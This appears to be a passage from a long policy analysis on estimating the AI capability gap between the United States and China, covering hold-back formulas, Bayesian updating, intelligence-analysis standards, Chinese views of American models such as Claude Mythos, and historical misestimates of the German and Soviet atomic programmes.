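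Secrecy prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes. Anyone can rerun most of CAISI's tests on V4, but nobody outside government can check a classified annex. Outsiders also can't tell how much effort the agencies devote to studying foreign AI. The government disclosed that it requested $81.9 billion for its main intelligence programme in 2027, but not how much of that was for this work. Secrecy protects sources, because publishing a precise fact about an unreleased Chinese model could expose the person who supplied it. But it also lets officials publish the findings that support their policy and withhold the rest.

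Travel restrictions in China have made collection harder. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's parent was holding their passports. These restrictions make it harder to recruit sources and reduce the chances for ordinary conversations at conferences, where foreign researchers learn what their Chinese colleagues are working on.

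Access to open sources can also be cut off. In 2023 Chinese data providers cut foreign access to some corporate and academic databases, and The Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies based on such records had helped prompt the change. The House committees noted reports that Beijing had considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, American analysts could no longer download and test them, and would have to depend much more on intercepts and human sources, which the public can't check.

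## Combining the evidence into one estimate

Tests measure the lag between released models, but military planners and negotiators mostly want to know about the models that developers have working. To get from one to the other, an analyst needs the two countries' hold-back times. If L is the lag between the public frontiers, and h_US and h_CN are the American and Chinese hold-back times, all in months, then:

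lag between internal frontiers = L + h_US − h_CN

The derivation takes three lines:

1. China's best internal model today will come out in h_CN months.
2. It will then match a model that American developers released L months earlier, which is L − h_CN months before today.
3. American developers had that model working h_US months before they released it, which is L + h_US − h_CN months before today.

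Suppose L is six months, h_US is three and h_CN is one. China's best internal model will come out next month and match an American model released five months ago. The American developer had that model working eight months ago.

The formula assumes that L and both hold-back times stay steady. The American model in the third line is several months old. If American companies began holding models back for longer last month, the change would not affect this lag until Chinese developers matched those models.

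### Putting in the numbers

All three inputs are uncertain, and the evidence for them gets weaker down the table.

| Input | Range in months | Basis | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 4 to 8 | Epoch AI's average for open models; CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 | 35% |
| h_US | 1.5 to 6 | Mythos Preview's minimum of six weeks before its announcement; an allowance for undisclosed models | 45% |
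| h_CN | 0 to 3 | A guess from commercial motives | 20% |

The shortest lag combines the lowest L and h_US with the highest h_CN, and the longest does the opposite:

- 4 + 1.5 − 3 = 2.5 months
- 8 + 6 − 0 = 14 months

American hold-back time contributes most to the spread. Maheshwari and colleagues report that Anthropic used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. The top of the hold-back range is cautiously set higher than the dated cases from 2026 require, and lowering it to four months would reduce the longest lag to 12 months.

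The full range overstates the uncertainty, because the lag would reach either end only if all three inputs were at their extremes together. If every value within each range is equally likely and the inputs are independent, there is a 90 percent chance that the lag is between about 5 and 11.5 months. The chance that it is within a month of 14 months is about 1 in 320. The shares in the table use the same assumptions.

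The inputs are not really independent, but the most obvious connection between them narrows the range further. If an American company delays a release by two months, L falls by two and h_US rises by two, so the internal lag stays the same. An analyst who combines a long L from one period with a long h_US from another may count the same months twice. The two changes would not cancel out if Chinese developers depended on distilling released American models, because the delay would then slow them down too.

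On the other hand, the range of 4 to 8 months for L may be too narrow, because its ends are two published estimates and both could be wrong. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes Epoch's central estimates for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months apart. This interval somewhat overstates the uncertainty about L, since a different set of benchmarks would probably move all the models' scores in the same direction.

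### If a Chinese developer is holding back

Suppose China's leading developer has a strong model and keeps it private for three to six months, perhaps because officials asked it to. With the other inputs unchanged, the range becomes −0.5 to 11 months, and the 90 percent range becomes about 2 to 8.5. A negative lag would mean China was ahead, but on these assumptions the chance of that is well under 1 in 1,000. Such a delay would therefore shorten the American lead by three months but almost certainly not end it.

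A sudden advance would matter more than a long delay. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and the model was about six months of ordinary progress ahead of the company's best released model. If a Chinese developer had made a similar jump, the true lag could be about six months shorter than the public evidence suggested, even with an h_CN of 1.5. The formula doesn't account for such jumps because it assumes steady progress.

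### Updating on a new release

How much new evidence should change an estimate depends on how surprising that evidence would be under each hypothesis. In July 2026, just before Moonshot released Kimi K3, an analyst might have considered two hypotheses about the public lag, that it was about three months or about eight. American policymakers still took reassurance from estimates of six to 12 months, so the analyst might have given the short lag a probability of 30 percent and the long one 70 percent.

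Suppose the analyst thinks a new Chinese flagship has a 60 percent chance of scoring near the top of an independent test if the lag is short, and a 15 percent chance if it is long. These figures are invented, as any analyst's would partly be. If the model does score near the top, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a short lag:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.15) ≈ 0.63

A published result changes the estimate less if the developer chose it to impress. Suppose the developer ran four such tests and published only the best score. Even with a long lag, the chance of at least one strong score is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48 percent.

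| What the analyst sees | Chance if the lag is short | Chance if the lag is long | New probability of a short lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong score on one independent test | 60% | 15% | 63% |
| Weak score on that test | 40% | 85% | 17% |
| Strong score, the best of four | 97% | 48% | 47% |

The second row is easy to forget because weak releases get little press coverage. An analyst who would move to 63 percent after a strong score has to move to 17 percent after a weak one. People who update only on releases that make the news will increasingly believe the gap is short.

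K3's third place on Artificial Analysis's index is close to the first row, because Moonshot did not choose the tests. Moonshot's own launch table is closer to the third row. The launch also came just before a Shanghai AI conference where President Xi was due to speak, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The timing can't have raised K3's score on outside tests, but if Moonshot released K3 early for the conference, L and h_CN both fell by the same amount and the gap between internal models did not change.

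The British and American finding that K3 was well behind in hacking came a week later. If that result was 30 percent likely with a short lag and 70 percent likely with a long one, the probability of a short lag falls from 63 percent to 42 percent. Some commentators had changed their estimates much more after the first evidence. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the new gap at a couple of weeks in its headline, and quoted the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk on the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month gap that K3 had overturned. An analyst who raised the probability of a short lag from 30 percent to 95 percent after a single release would have to think the result about 44 times as likely with a short lag as with a long one.

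### Rules from intelligence analysis

American intelligence agencies have rules for judgements of this kind. The main ones are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive also called ICD 203. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for 2027 would write these rules into law.

**Likelihood and confidence.** Likelihood is how probable something is, and confidence is how good the basis for that judgement is. ICD 203 gives each likelihood term a range, such as 55 to 80 percent for "likely" and 80 to 95 percent for "very likely". It also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The estimate above would read: "China's internal frontier is very likely 5 to 11.5 months behind. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have almost no dates for Chinese hold-back."

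The second sentence is harder to standardise. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, points out that ICD 203 never defined confidence levels, so agencies use the term inconsistently. In The Cipher Brief, a practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. The practitioner adds that the best work is often a quick email or phone call, where a seven-point scale doesn't help.

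**Competing hypotheses.** ICD 203 requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives and, where appropriate, to name the signs that would change their judgement. K3's strong scores have at least four possible explanations, and each predicts something different:

- If Chinese research has caught up, later models should keep pace even after American companies block distillation.
- If K3 owes its scores to distillation, the lag should grow some months after the blocking starts.
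- If the tests flattered K3, the gap should stay wide on private ones.
- If American companies are releasing models later, their next releases should be unusually large jumps.

More than one may be true, which is a reason to give each a probability instead of picking a winner.

**Reports with one origin.** In spring 2026, Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* and later Axios all reported the eight-month lag. All three were repeating CAISI, so they amount to one piece of evidence. If CAISI's finding should triple the odds of a long lag, a reader who starts at even odds reaches 75 percent by counting it once and 96 percent by counting it three times. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months is a better second source because the institute ran its own tests, though the estimate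 covers only hacking. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that it was down from a range of six to ten months for most of 2025.

**Saying in advance what would change the estimate.** Days before Kimi K3 came out, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese companies were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. K3 then ranked behind only two American models. Whether that refutes the forecast depends on what "truly" means. It would have been much easier to check a forecast that no Chinese model would come within three months of the American public frontier on a named index before 2027.

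### Do such methods improve accuracy?

National security officials are badly overconfident when they answer quickly. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected about 63,000 probability estimates from nearly 1,900 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time.

Friedman graded the officials' probability estimates with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Officials who first spent two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest. The reading helped, but both groups would have done better by answering 50 percent every time, which scores 0.250.

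Another experiment in Friedman's study supports listing alternatives. Half the officials estimated the chance that one group had killed more civilians than another, and half estimated the reverse. Across 280 such questions, the two averages added up to 110 percent, when they should total at most 100. People asked about one hypothesis tend to find reasons to believe it, so an official who asks only "Has China caught up?" will probably get an estimate that is too high.

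Finished intelligence reports can have the opposite fault, underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit and found 94 percent on the right side of even odds. Making the analysts' probabilities more extreme cut the average calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6, though the correction was fitted to the same forecasts and might do less well on new ones. These analysts had time, colleagues and expert knowledge, while Friedman's officials were filling in a survey. Someone estimating the AI gap may have the time too, but nobody has been able to check past estimates of the internal lag, so "likely" would be safer than "very likely" in the sample judgement above.

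There is less evidence that following ICD 203 makes forecasts better. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, graded 105 reports by trainee Dutch analysts on seven of ICD 203's nine standards. Reports that turned out right had scored higher than those that turned out wrong, but the link between grades and accurate probabilities was fairly weak (a correlation of −0.36 with the Brier score, where lower is better). Grades for describing sources and for analysing alternatives had no significant correlation with the Brier score. Better analysts may also write more careful reports, in which case the standards themselves did little to improve accuracy.

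In the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, the best-known technique for comparing hypotheses, an analyst fills in a table comparing each piece of evidence with each hypothesis and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Experiments have found little or no benefit to accuracy. In one, British analysts gave probabilities for four possibilities, only one of which could be true. Their figures added up to 154 percent on average without the technique and 177 percent with it. Scaling each analyst's figures to total 100 percent and then averaging them across the group removed 61 percent of the error. Averaging several people's estimates is therefore probably more useful than asking one person to fill in a table.

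### A checklist for someone else's estimate

1. Does it concern released models or internal ones? If internal, what hold-back times does it assume for each country?
2. Does it compare the two countries, or open models with closed ones, and in which kinds of work?
3. Who chose the tests, and could developers have trained on them?
4. How did the author turn scores into months? As scaling01 notes, counting from the nearest American model above or below biases the answer, and trend lines can hide a real change of pace.
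5. Is there a range, and which assumption contributes most to it?
6. How many of the sources are independent?
7. Did the author say beforehand what would change the estimate, and has it changed when that happened?

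## How Chinese officials and analysts assess American AI

People in China also have to judge American models from outside, and foreigners know much less about how they do it than about how Americans assess Chinese models. China has no well-known counterpart to CAISI's estimates of the gap in months. The public record consists mostly of remarks by company scientists, essays by think-tank researchers and articles in state media, and most foreign readers rely on translations of a small part of it.

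### Who does the assessing

| Group | Examples | What they publish | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company scientists | Tang Jie of Zhipu, Justin Lin of Alibaba | Technical reports, talks, social media posts | Engineers, customers, investors |
| State research institutes | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), Chinese Academy of Sciences | Guides, journal articles, bulletins on foreign research | Ministries, industry |
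| Security think tanks | China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Policy essays, some in English | Officials, foreign experts |
| Military researchers | Institutes of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) | Journal articles on AI in warfare | Officers, weapons planners |
| State media | China Daily, the broadcaster CCTV | News, interviews | The public, foreign readers |

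The public essays are probably a small part of what the think tanks write. CICIR, for example, has links to the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. The state institutes' public work is often practical. In 2026 CAICT and Tencent Cloud published a guide to securing AI agents. *Artificial intelligence for cybersecurity* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in the Academy's own journal, cites the guide.

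A much older system for following foreign science underlies these institutions. CSET traces it to statutes from 1958 and counts about 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives, who cover all of science and technology. The system helped China develop nuclear weapons, and top leaders still rely on it for national decisions. According to CSET, the state has also funded Supermind, an AI-based platform for tracking millions of scientists and researchers worldwide.

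The Diplomat's *China's National Power and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the United States has nothing like the Chinese system and uses its limited capacity mainly to support secret collection. In congressional testimony, William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst and a former American intelligence official, called the American efforts "worse than useless" because people took them as proof that somebody was doing the job. Hannas wants Washington to build a better system, so he has a reason to stress how good China's is. The size of the Chinese system also matters less for AI than for most sciences, because its 100,000 people can't read papers that Google decides not to publish.

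Least is known about how the People's Liberation Army (PLA) assesses American AI. Recorded Future (2023), a company that studies security threats, found that the PLA uses open sources to follow foreign weapons and technology, and increasingly buys such research from private Chinese companies and universities. Any conclusions the PLA has reached about Claude or GPT are secret.

### What Chinese analysts can see

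Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but Chinese programmers are fond of it, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. Users can reach foreign models through "AI transfer stations", which resell access in bulk. In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security's *AI Transfer Stations* warned that some of these services were unlicensed and insecure, and that users' data had leaked or been resold. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) took the warning as a sign that Beijing was extending its scrutiny from developers to these intermediaries.

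A transfer station is also a poor way to test a model, because the tester can't be sure that the reseller is passing questions to the model it advertises. Large companies seem to have better access. Moonshot reported how often Claude Fable 5's safeguards had handed tasks to a weaker model in one programming test, which suggests it ran the test itself. But the safeguards were still on, so such tests probably understate what American models can do, especially in hacking.

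Chinese analysts can fill some of the gap in their knowledge from published documents. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model, so an analyst in Beijing could read test results for a model that no Chinese company could use. The analyst could also read OpenAI's figures on its own research, METR's assessment of Anthropic and the documents for Anthropic's share sale. Some knowledge also comes from people who have worked at American labs, such as Yao Shunyu, who worked at OpenAI before he became chief AI scientist at Tencent.

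Chinese analysts can't see what the system cards leave out, or any internal model that its developer hasn't mentioned. Founder Park, a Chinese technology outlet for entrepreneurs, expected this to get worse after Mythos. In ChinaTalk's translation, it argued that if American companies stopped selling their best models, lagging developers would be unable to distil them and would struggle to find out how they worked.

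Access can also disappear suddenly. In a July note for the consultancy Gartner, *Anthropic Claude Fable 5与Mythos 5模型暂停服务*, Zhao, Chen and Yu (2026) reported that an American export-control directive had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They advised Chinese companies not to build systems that depend on a single model.

### The Beijing discussion of January 2026

The frankest Chinese assessments come from the AGI-Next summit (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), which Tsinghua University and Zhipu held in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Tang Jie warned there that the gap might be widening, despite the excitement about Chinese open models.

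Two English versions of Tang's remark give different reasons. eWeek, relying on the South China Morning Post, reports that Tang pointed to unreleased American models. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), his reason is that American models are "mostly still closed-source". Anyone with access can test a closed model such as GPT-5.5, so its ability is not hidden the way an unreleased model's is. ChinaTalk translated an abridged transcript, so Tang may have given both reasons. Still, his remark is weaker evidence of a hidden American lead than eWeek's version suggests.

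Later, the moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), who led Alibaba's Qwen team, called this "a dangerous question", since speakers at such events aren't supposed to be discouraging. Pressed for a number, he said 20 percent and added that this was already very optimistic.

Lin's main reason was computing power. He thought the United States might have ten to 100 times as much as China. He also said that companies like OpenAI put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. Other figures suggest that his range is reasonable. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft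 planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of about $160 billion each and about nine times Alibaba's yearly amount. Jake Sullivan's figure for chip production, 4 percent of Nvidia's, implies a ratio of 25 to one.

By Lin's account, the gap in computing power for research is larger than the gap in total computing power. Suppose an American company has 30 times as much computing power as a Chinese one and uses half of it for research, while the Chinese company can spare only a tenth. (These shares are invented.) The American company then has 150 times as much for research.

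Yao Shunyu disagreed with Lin and thought the probability was "quite high". He argued that Chinese companies can reproduce almost anything within months once someone has shown that it works, as they had in manufacturing and electric cars. To lead, they would need advanced chipmaking machines, business customers willing to pay, and more people prepared to try ideas that might fail. Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology was also fairly optimistic, especially about consumer products, because China had caught up on the internet. Tang gave no number. He conceded that China was behind in research, particularly in company laboratories, but thought that younger researchers were more willing to take risks.

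eWeek summarised the speakers' estimates as "less than 20%", but Lin was the only one who gave a figure, and it was exactly 20. His answer also says little about the size of the gap in January. A country could be three months behind and still have only a one-in-five chance of producing the leading company, if the same shortage of chips kept it three months behind every year.

Yao also said that China attaches too much importance to leaderboards, and that Claude might not top the programming rankings although everyone knew it was one of the most usable models. Chinese engineers who use Claude every day may therefore have a better idea of the gap than people who rely on the rankings that Chinese newspapers quote.

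The Chinese business publication Caixin reported this pessimism two days later in *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026). So Chinese experts can say in public that their country is behind, at least when discussing technology and chips.

By June, Tang sounded more hopeful. He told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Claude Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. He could have believed this and still thought the gap was not shrinking, so the prediction does not necessarily contradict his January remarks. A Chinese model that matched Mythos Preview in late December would do so nearly nine months after Anthropic announced it and ten months after Anthropic's staff began using it.

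### Officials and state media

In October 2026, China Daily reported the 3 percent gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence and called it the lowest on record. It supported the figure with rankings from Artificial Analysis and usage data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The state newspaper therefore relied mainly on foreign measurements to describe China's progress. This makes sense if it wants foreign readers to believe the figures, but it means the article adds no independent evidence about the size of the gap.

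The article's Chinese experts were just as positive. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua, said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind. Both figures look doubtful. Epoch AI found that the gap had not exceeded 14 months since 2023, so Zhang seems to have exaggerated how far behind China used to be. His current figure is well below the six to eight months that CAISI measured for the Chinese models it tested in 2026. Together, his figures make China's progress look several times faster than it was. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of CAICT, said more vaguely that Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities and sometimes better in Chinese.

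State television had presented a similar view in January, the month of the Beijing summit. In *A CCTV conversation*, a translated discussion published by the newsletter Geopolitechs, the entrepreneur Wang Qian recalled that people used to doubt whether China had enough talent. According to the newsletter's summary, most now accepted that China was comparable to the United States in talent and frontier research, though gaps remained in computing power and semiconductors. Only weeks earlier, Tang had said there was a gap in research too. Alibaba Cloud, which sells Chinese models, published excerpts from the CCTV discussion on its own account.

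Security officials have a different message. In September 2025 Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote in an official journal that certain countries were suppressing China's cyber industry and exploiting their "first-mover" advantage, according to *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025). A year later, in the same journal, he named two American models and described a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. According to Martin, Chen did not accuse anyone of using the models against China. Readers could conclude from China Daily's business pages that China had almost caught up, and from Chen's later article that America had a dangerous new weapon. Both accounts can be true, because China is further behind in hacking than in general ability. But each also suits its author, and Chen's ministry would benefit from a larger cyber threat.

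### Responses to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of a model in April 2026 was a good test of whether Chinese observers believe American companies. The observers had reason to be sceptical, because nobody in China could try the model and Anthropic was hostile to China. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants advanced chips kept out of China and has called its ruling party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments. Some Chinese users call Claude "anti-China AI".

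ChinaTalk found few Chinese commentators who openly doubted Anthropic's claims about what Mythos could do. An anonymous security researcher joked to the outlet X.PIN that if all the claims were true, half the people in internet security should jump into a river. The researcher thought the danger was that unskilled people could carry out attacks that used to take experts months, and approved of giving large companies access first.

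Commentators were more cynical about Anthropic's motives. Founder Park suggested that the company could make money by charging for protection against its own model. The technology account Cyber Zen Heart thought that Anthropic had real safety concerns but was also defending its prices. It treated the price as evidence of capability, arguing that Anthropic would not have created a new tier above Opus unless Mythos was much better. This is a sensible way to assess a model one can't use, but the account got the numbers wrong. It put Mythos at $25 per million input tokens against $15 for Opus 4.6, a difference of 67 percent. Anthropic had already cut the Opus price to $5, so Mythos cost five times as much, and by its own reasoning the account should have inferred a larger gap in capability.

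China-based analysts at the consultancy IDC worried most about access to Mythos. Chinese banks, power companies and government offices run much of the same software as American ones. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos to find and repair flaws in that software, while Chinese companies would have to look for the same flaws unaided. This argument is weaker for open-source software, because anyone can install a published repair. But attackers can also study the repair to learn where the flaw was, so users who install it late are in more danger than before it was published.

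*AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), an essay by a CICIR official, called Mythos part of a "generational leap", described Anthropic's partners as an exclusive AI club that shut out most countries, and concluded that China needed technology it could control. The essay relies on Anthropic's own account and on press coverage, so it shows that a researcher close to the security services found it useful to accept the claims, but not that Chinese intelligence had confirmed them. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, went further and compared Mythos to a "cyber nuclear weapon", according to OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. He wanted China to build an equivalent, which would benefit companies like 360 commercially.

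### Responses to export controls

Chinese scientists mostly say American chip controls are effective, while officials mostly call them unjust. Lin and Yao both named chips or chipmaking machines as a main constraint. Lin had a patriotic reason not to say so, because American officials could quote him as proof that the controls were working, which makes his statement more believable. But he also had a commercial reason to say it, since Alibaba would gain from any government help in getting more chips.

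The official response has been to replace American chips. Chan told the House committee that Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 percent or more of the market before 2023. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. In the essay, Li argues for self-reliance from the Chinese side and presents Mythos as a new reason for a policy already in place.

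### Do they think America is racing toward superintelligence?

Some Chinese scholars think the United States is aiming for at least AGI. In the essay *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Lu, a scholar at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, describes an American approach that treats AGI as the ultimate goal and concentrates resources on ever better models. In Lu's account, China puts more weight on applying AI throughout the economy, and its strategy documents do not use the term AGI.

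Lu presents the policies of three presidents as one long plan, which makes American policy look more deliberate than it was. According to the essay, Washington began systematically preparing for AGI in 2016, with a report from the Obama White House. But that report said general AI was at least decades away and should have little effect on current policy. American observers make a similar mistake when they treat every Chinese company's open release as part of a national strategy.

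Other Chinese writers think the Americans are pursuing the wrong goal. Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects America's "AI bubble" to burst and considers China's AI industry more resilient. Some analysts see claims about powerful AI as a way for companies to gain influence. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* describes commentators who think firms such as Anthropic talk about national security to prove their own importance. Suspicion of the American state is older. Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, two academics whose work appears in CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of AI*, argued after ChatGPT came out that the United States was using its lead in AI to maintain its hegemony.

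Some people in China take superintelligence seriously. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that the industry now regards AGI as "a matter of certainty" and only a starting point for something greater, according to the newsletter High Capacity. The clearest division is between company leaders, some of whom talk about superintelligence much like their American competitors, and official policy, which hardly mentions it.

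### Errors and incentives on both sides

Advocates of more spending in either country have a reason to make the rival look strong. Americans who want tighter export controls have reason to say that China has nearly caught up, as do Chinese scientists who want more chips to say that America is far ahead. At the Beijing summit, Tang suggested that the government could help give researchers more time for real innovation, and the moderator closed the panel by calling for more capital and computing power. Such pessimism in China tends to make the gap look longer than it is, while alarm in Washington makes it look shorter.

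The pressure toward optimism is stronger in China. An American official who says the country is losing may annoy the president, but can find a newspaper, a think tank or an opposition party that agrees. A Chinese official who says that national policy has failed can find far less support, so praising China's progress is safer and may also look loyal. Lin's nervousness about the moderator's question suggests that scientists feel this pressure too. Companies also have commercial reasons to sound optimistic. Zhipu had just sold shares in Hong Kong when Tang warned in January that the gap might be widening. His statement is more credible than most because it risked disappointing new investors.

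People in both countries have also doubted China's ability to innovate. Hannas told Congress that Americans had long clung to a myth that China can't create new technology. Yao and Lin said their own industry is very good at improving proven ideas but slow to risk money on unproven ones. If they are right, the lag should stay short but rarely disappear. But they may be repeating a stereotype, and Tang believed that a younger generation was already proving it wrong.

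### The leadership's private view

Nobody outside a small circle in Beijing knows how large President Xi and his colleagues think the gap is, or whether they expect American companies to build superintelligence. Their public statements concern policy, not the quality of American models. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* reports that after a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, state television's headline stressed self-reliance and an application-oriented approach. In July 2026, Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

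The nearest thing to a glimpse of official thinking is an August 2026 Bloomberg report, described in InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026). Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that officials in Beijing feared Mythos and similar models could become offensive weapons, and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary uses. They also said the officials were preparing possible sanctions in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. The report is consistent with Chen's article a month later, so the concern was probably real. But the two governments were preparing for talks on AI when the report came out, which gave Chinese officials a reason to let Washington know they were worried. The report also does not show whether the fear had reached Xi.

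Beijing's actions may be a better guide to its view of American AI than its statements. eWeek noted in January that Beijing had reportedly urged some companies to pause purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips soon after Washington agreed to allow their sale. Leaders who expected America to win a decisive lead within a year or two would more likely have let companies buy every chip they could. But they may also have doubted that the supply would last or wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, and they made this choice three months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

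It is also unclear how good the leaders' information is. They have consulted company founders directly, and the premier invited MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, to a meeting in early 2026, after earlier inviting DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. In *China's Mythos Moment*, one contributor points out that everyone in China with the expertise to brief the government on frontier AI also has a stake in the race. These advisers could seek more support by telling the leadership either that China is close behind or that it is far behind, and few officials could check which was true.

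## How estimates have gone wrong in both directions

American officials overestimated the German atomic bomb programme, underestimated the Soviet one and then overestimated Soviet missiles. Outsiders can check this because governments have since opened many of the files, but they can't yet check what leaders in Washington or Beijing privately believe about each other's AI.

### The German bomb

In the early 1940s, many physicists in the United States believed Germany was ahead in developing an atomic bomb, perhaps by as much as two years, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Scientists in Germany had been the first to split uranium, in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, was working for the Nazi government. According to HistoryNet, the Germans had also started uranium research two years before the Americans and had quickly repaired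 Allied damage to a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors need.

All of this was true, but the physicists also assumed that a country able to attempt a bomb would make an all-out effort to build one. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* explains that the Germans had concluded by late 1942 that such an effort would probably fail. They continued their research but never built an industry around it. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, they expected to win the war before anyone could finish a bomb.

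The Americans took nearly two more years to find this out. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, took over all atomic intelligence in mid-1943. That autumn he created the Alsos mission, a small group of scientists and soldiers who followed the Allied armies through Europe. In November 1944 they searched the university at Strasbourg, where the Nazis had placed several leading physicists. The physicists they captured revealed little, but their papers convinced Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

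Germany's last reactor had not sustained a chain reaction when the Alsos mission reached it in spring 1945. The Americans had achieved one in December 1942, so Germany was more than two years behind, and those who had feared a two-year German lead were wrong by over four years. The fear had helped refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard win support for an American bomb, but their own fear was sincere.

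### The Soviet test of August 1949

American intelligence analysts first forecast in October 1946 that the Soviet Union would develop an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that their later forecasts became more precise but less accurate. By July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. According to Burr (2009), they repeated it again on 20 September, three weeks after the test, because they had so little contact with the scientists investigating it.

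The forecast relied heavily on the Soviet Union being short of uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which contained 50 percent uranium or more, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. Western governments had also restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium ore. Some secret reporting supported the forecast too. The CIA's July 1948 memo to President Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, included a report that a year earlier the lack of progress had seriously disturbed the highest Soviet authority.

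The best evidence against the forecast came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld in Soviet-occupied Germany. A source there reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the whole United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure, in such quantities, could only be for extracting uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts knew this, but they thought the Soviet Union had only about 2,700 tons of uranium, which would have run out in less than four years at that rate. They therefore concluded that the programme was going badly. Their figure came from pre-war geological surveys and left out deposits that the Soviets were already mining in the Urals.

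The analysts based their timetable on the Manhattan Project. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had at best a small reactor like the one the Americans had in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months after that, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and called the result, January 1950, the absolute lower limit for a Soviet bomb. The Soviets tested one four months earlier. They had known from the start that a bomb would work, and Burr estimates that spying on the American programme saved them a year or two.

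British intelligence, which also assumed that the Soviets were short of uranium, forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951. Because both countries' forecasts relied on that assumption, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

Nobody had an obvious interest in a low estimate, but a low estimate was convenient for a government that had dismantled much of its wartime intelligence system. Houghton describes a vicious cycle in which reassuring estimates slowed efforts to improve the agencies that produced them. The analysts also assumed that the export restrictions were working. Analysts of China's AI progress can make the same mistake with chip controls. If they assume that American controls are slowing China down, they can't use the resulting estimate as evidence that the controls work.

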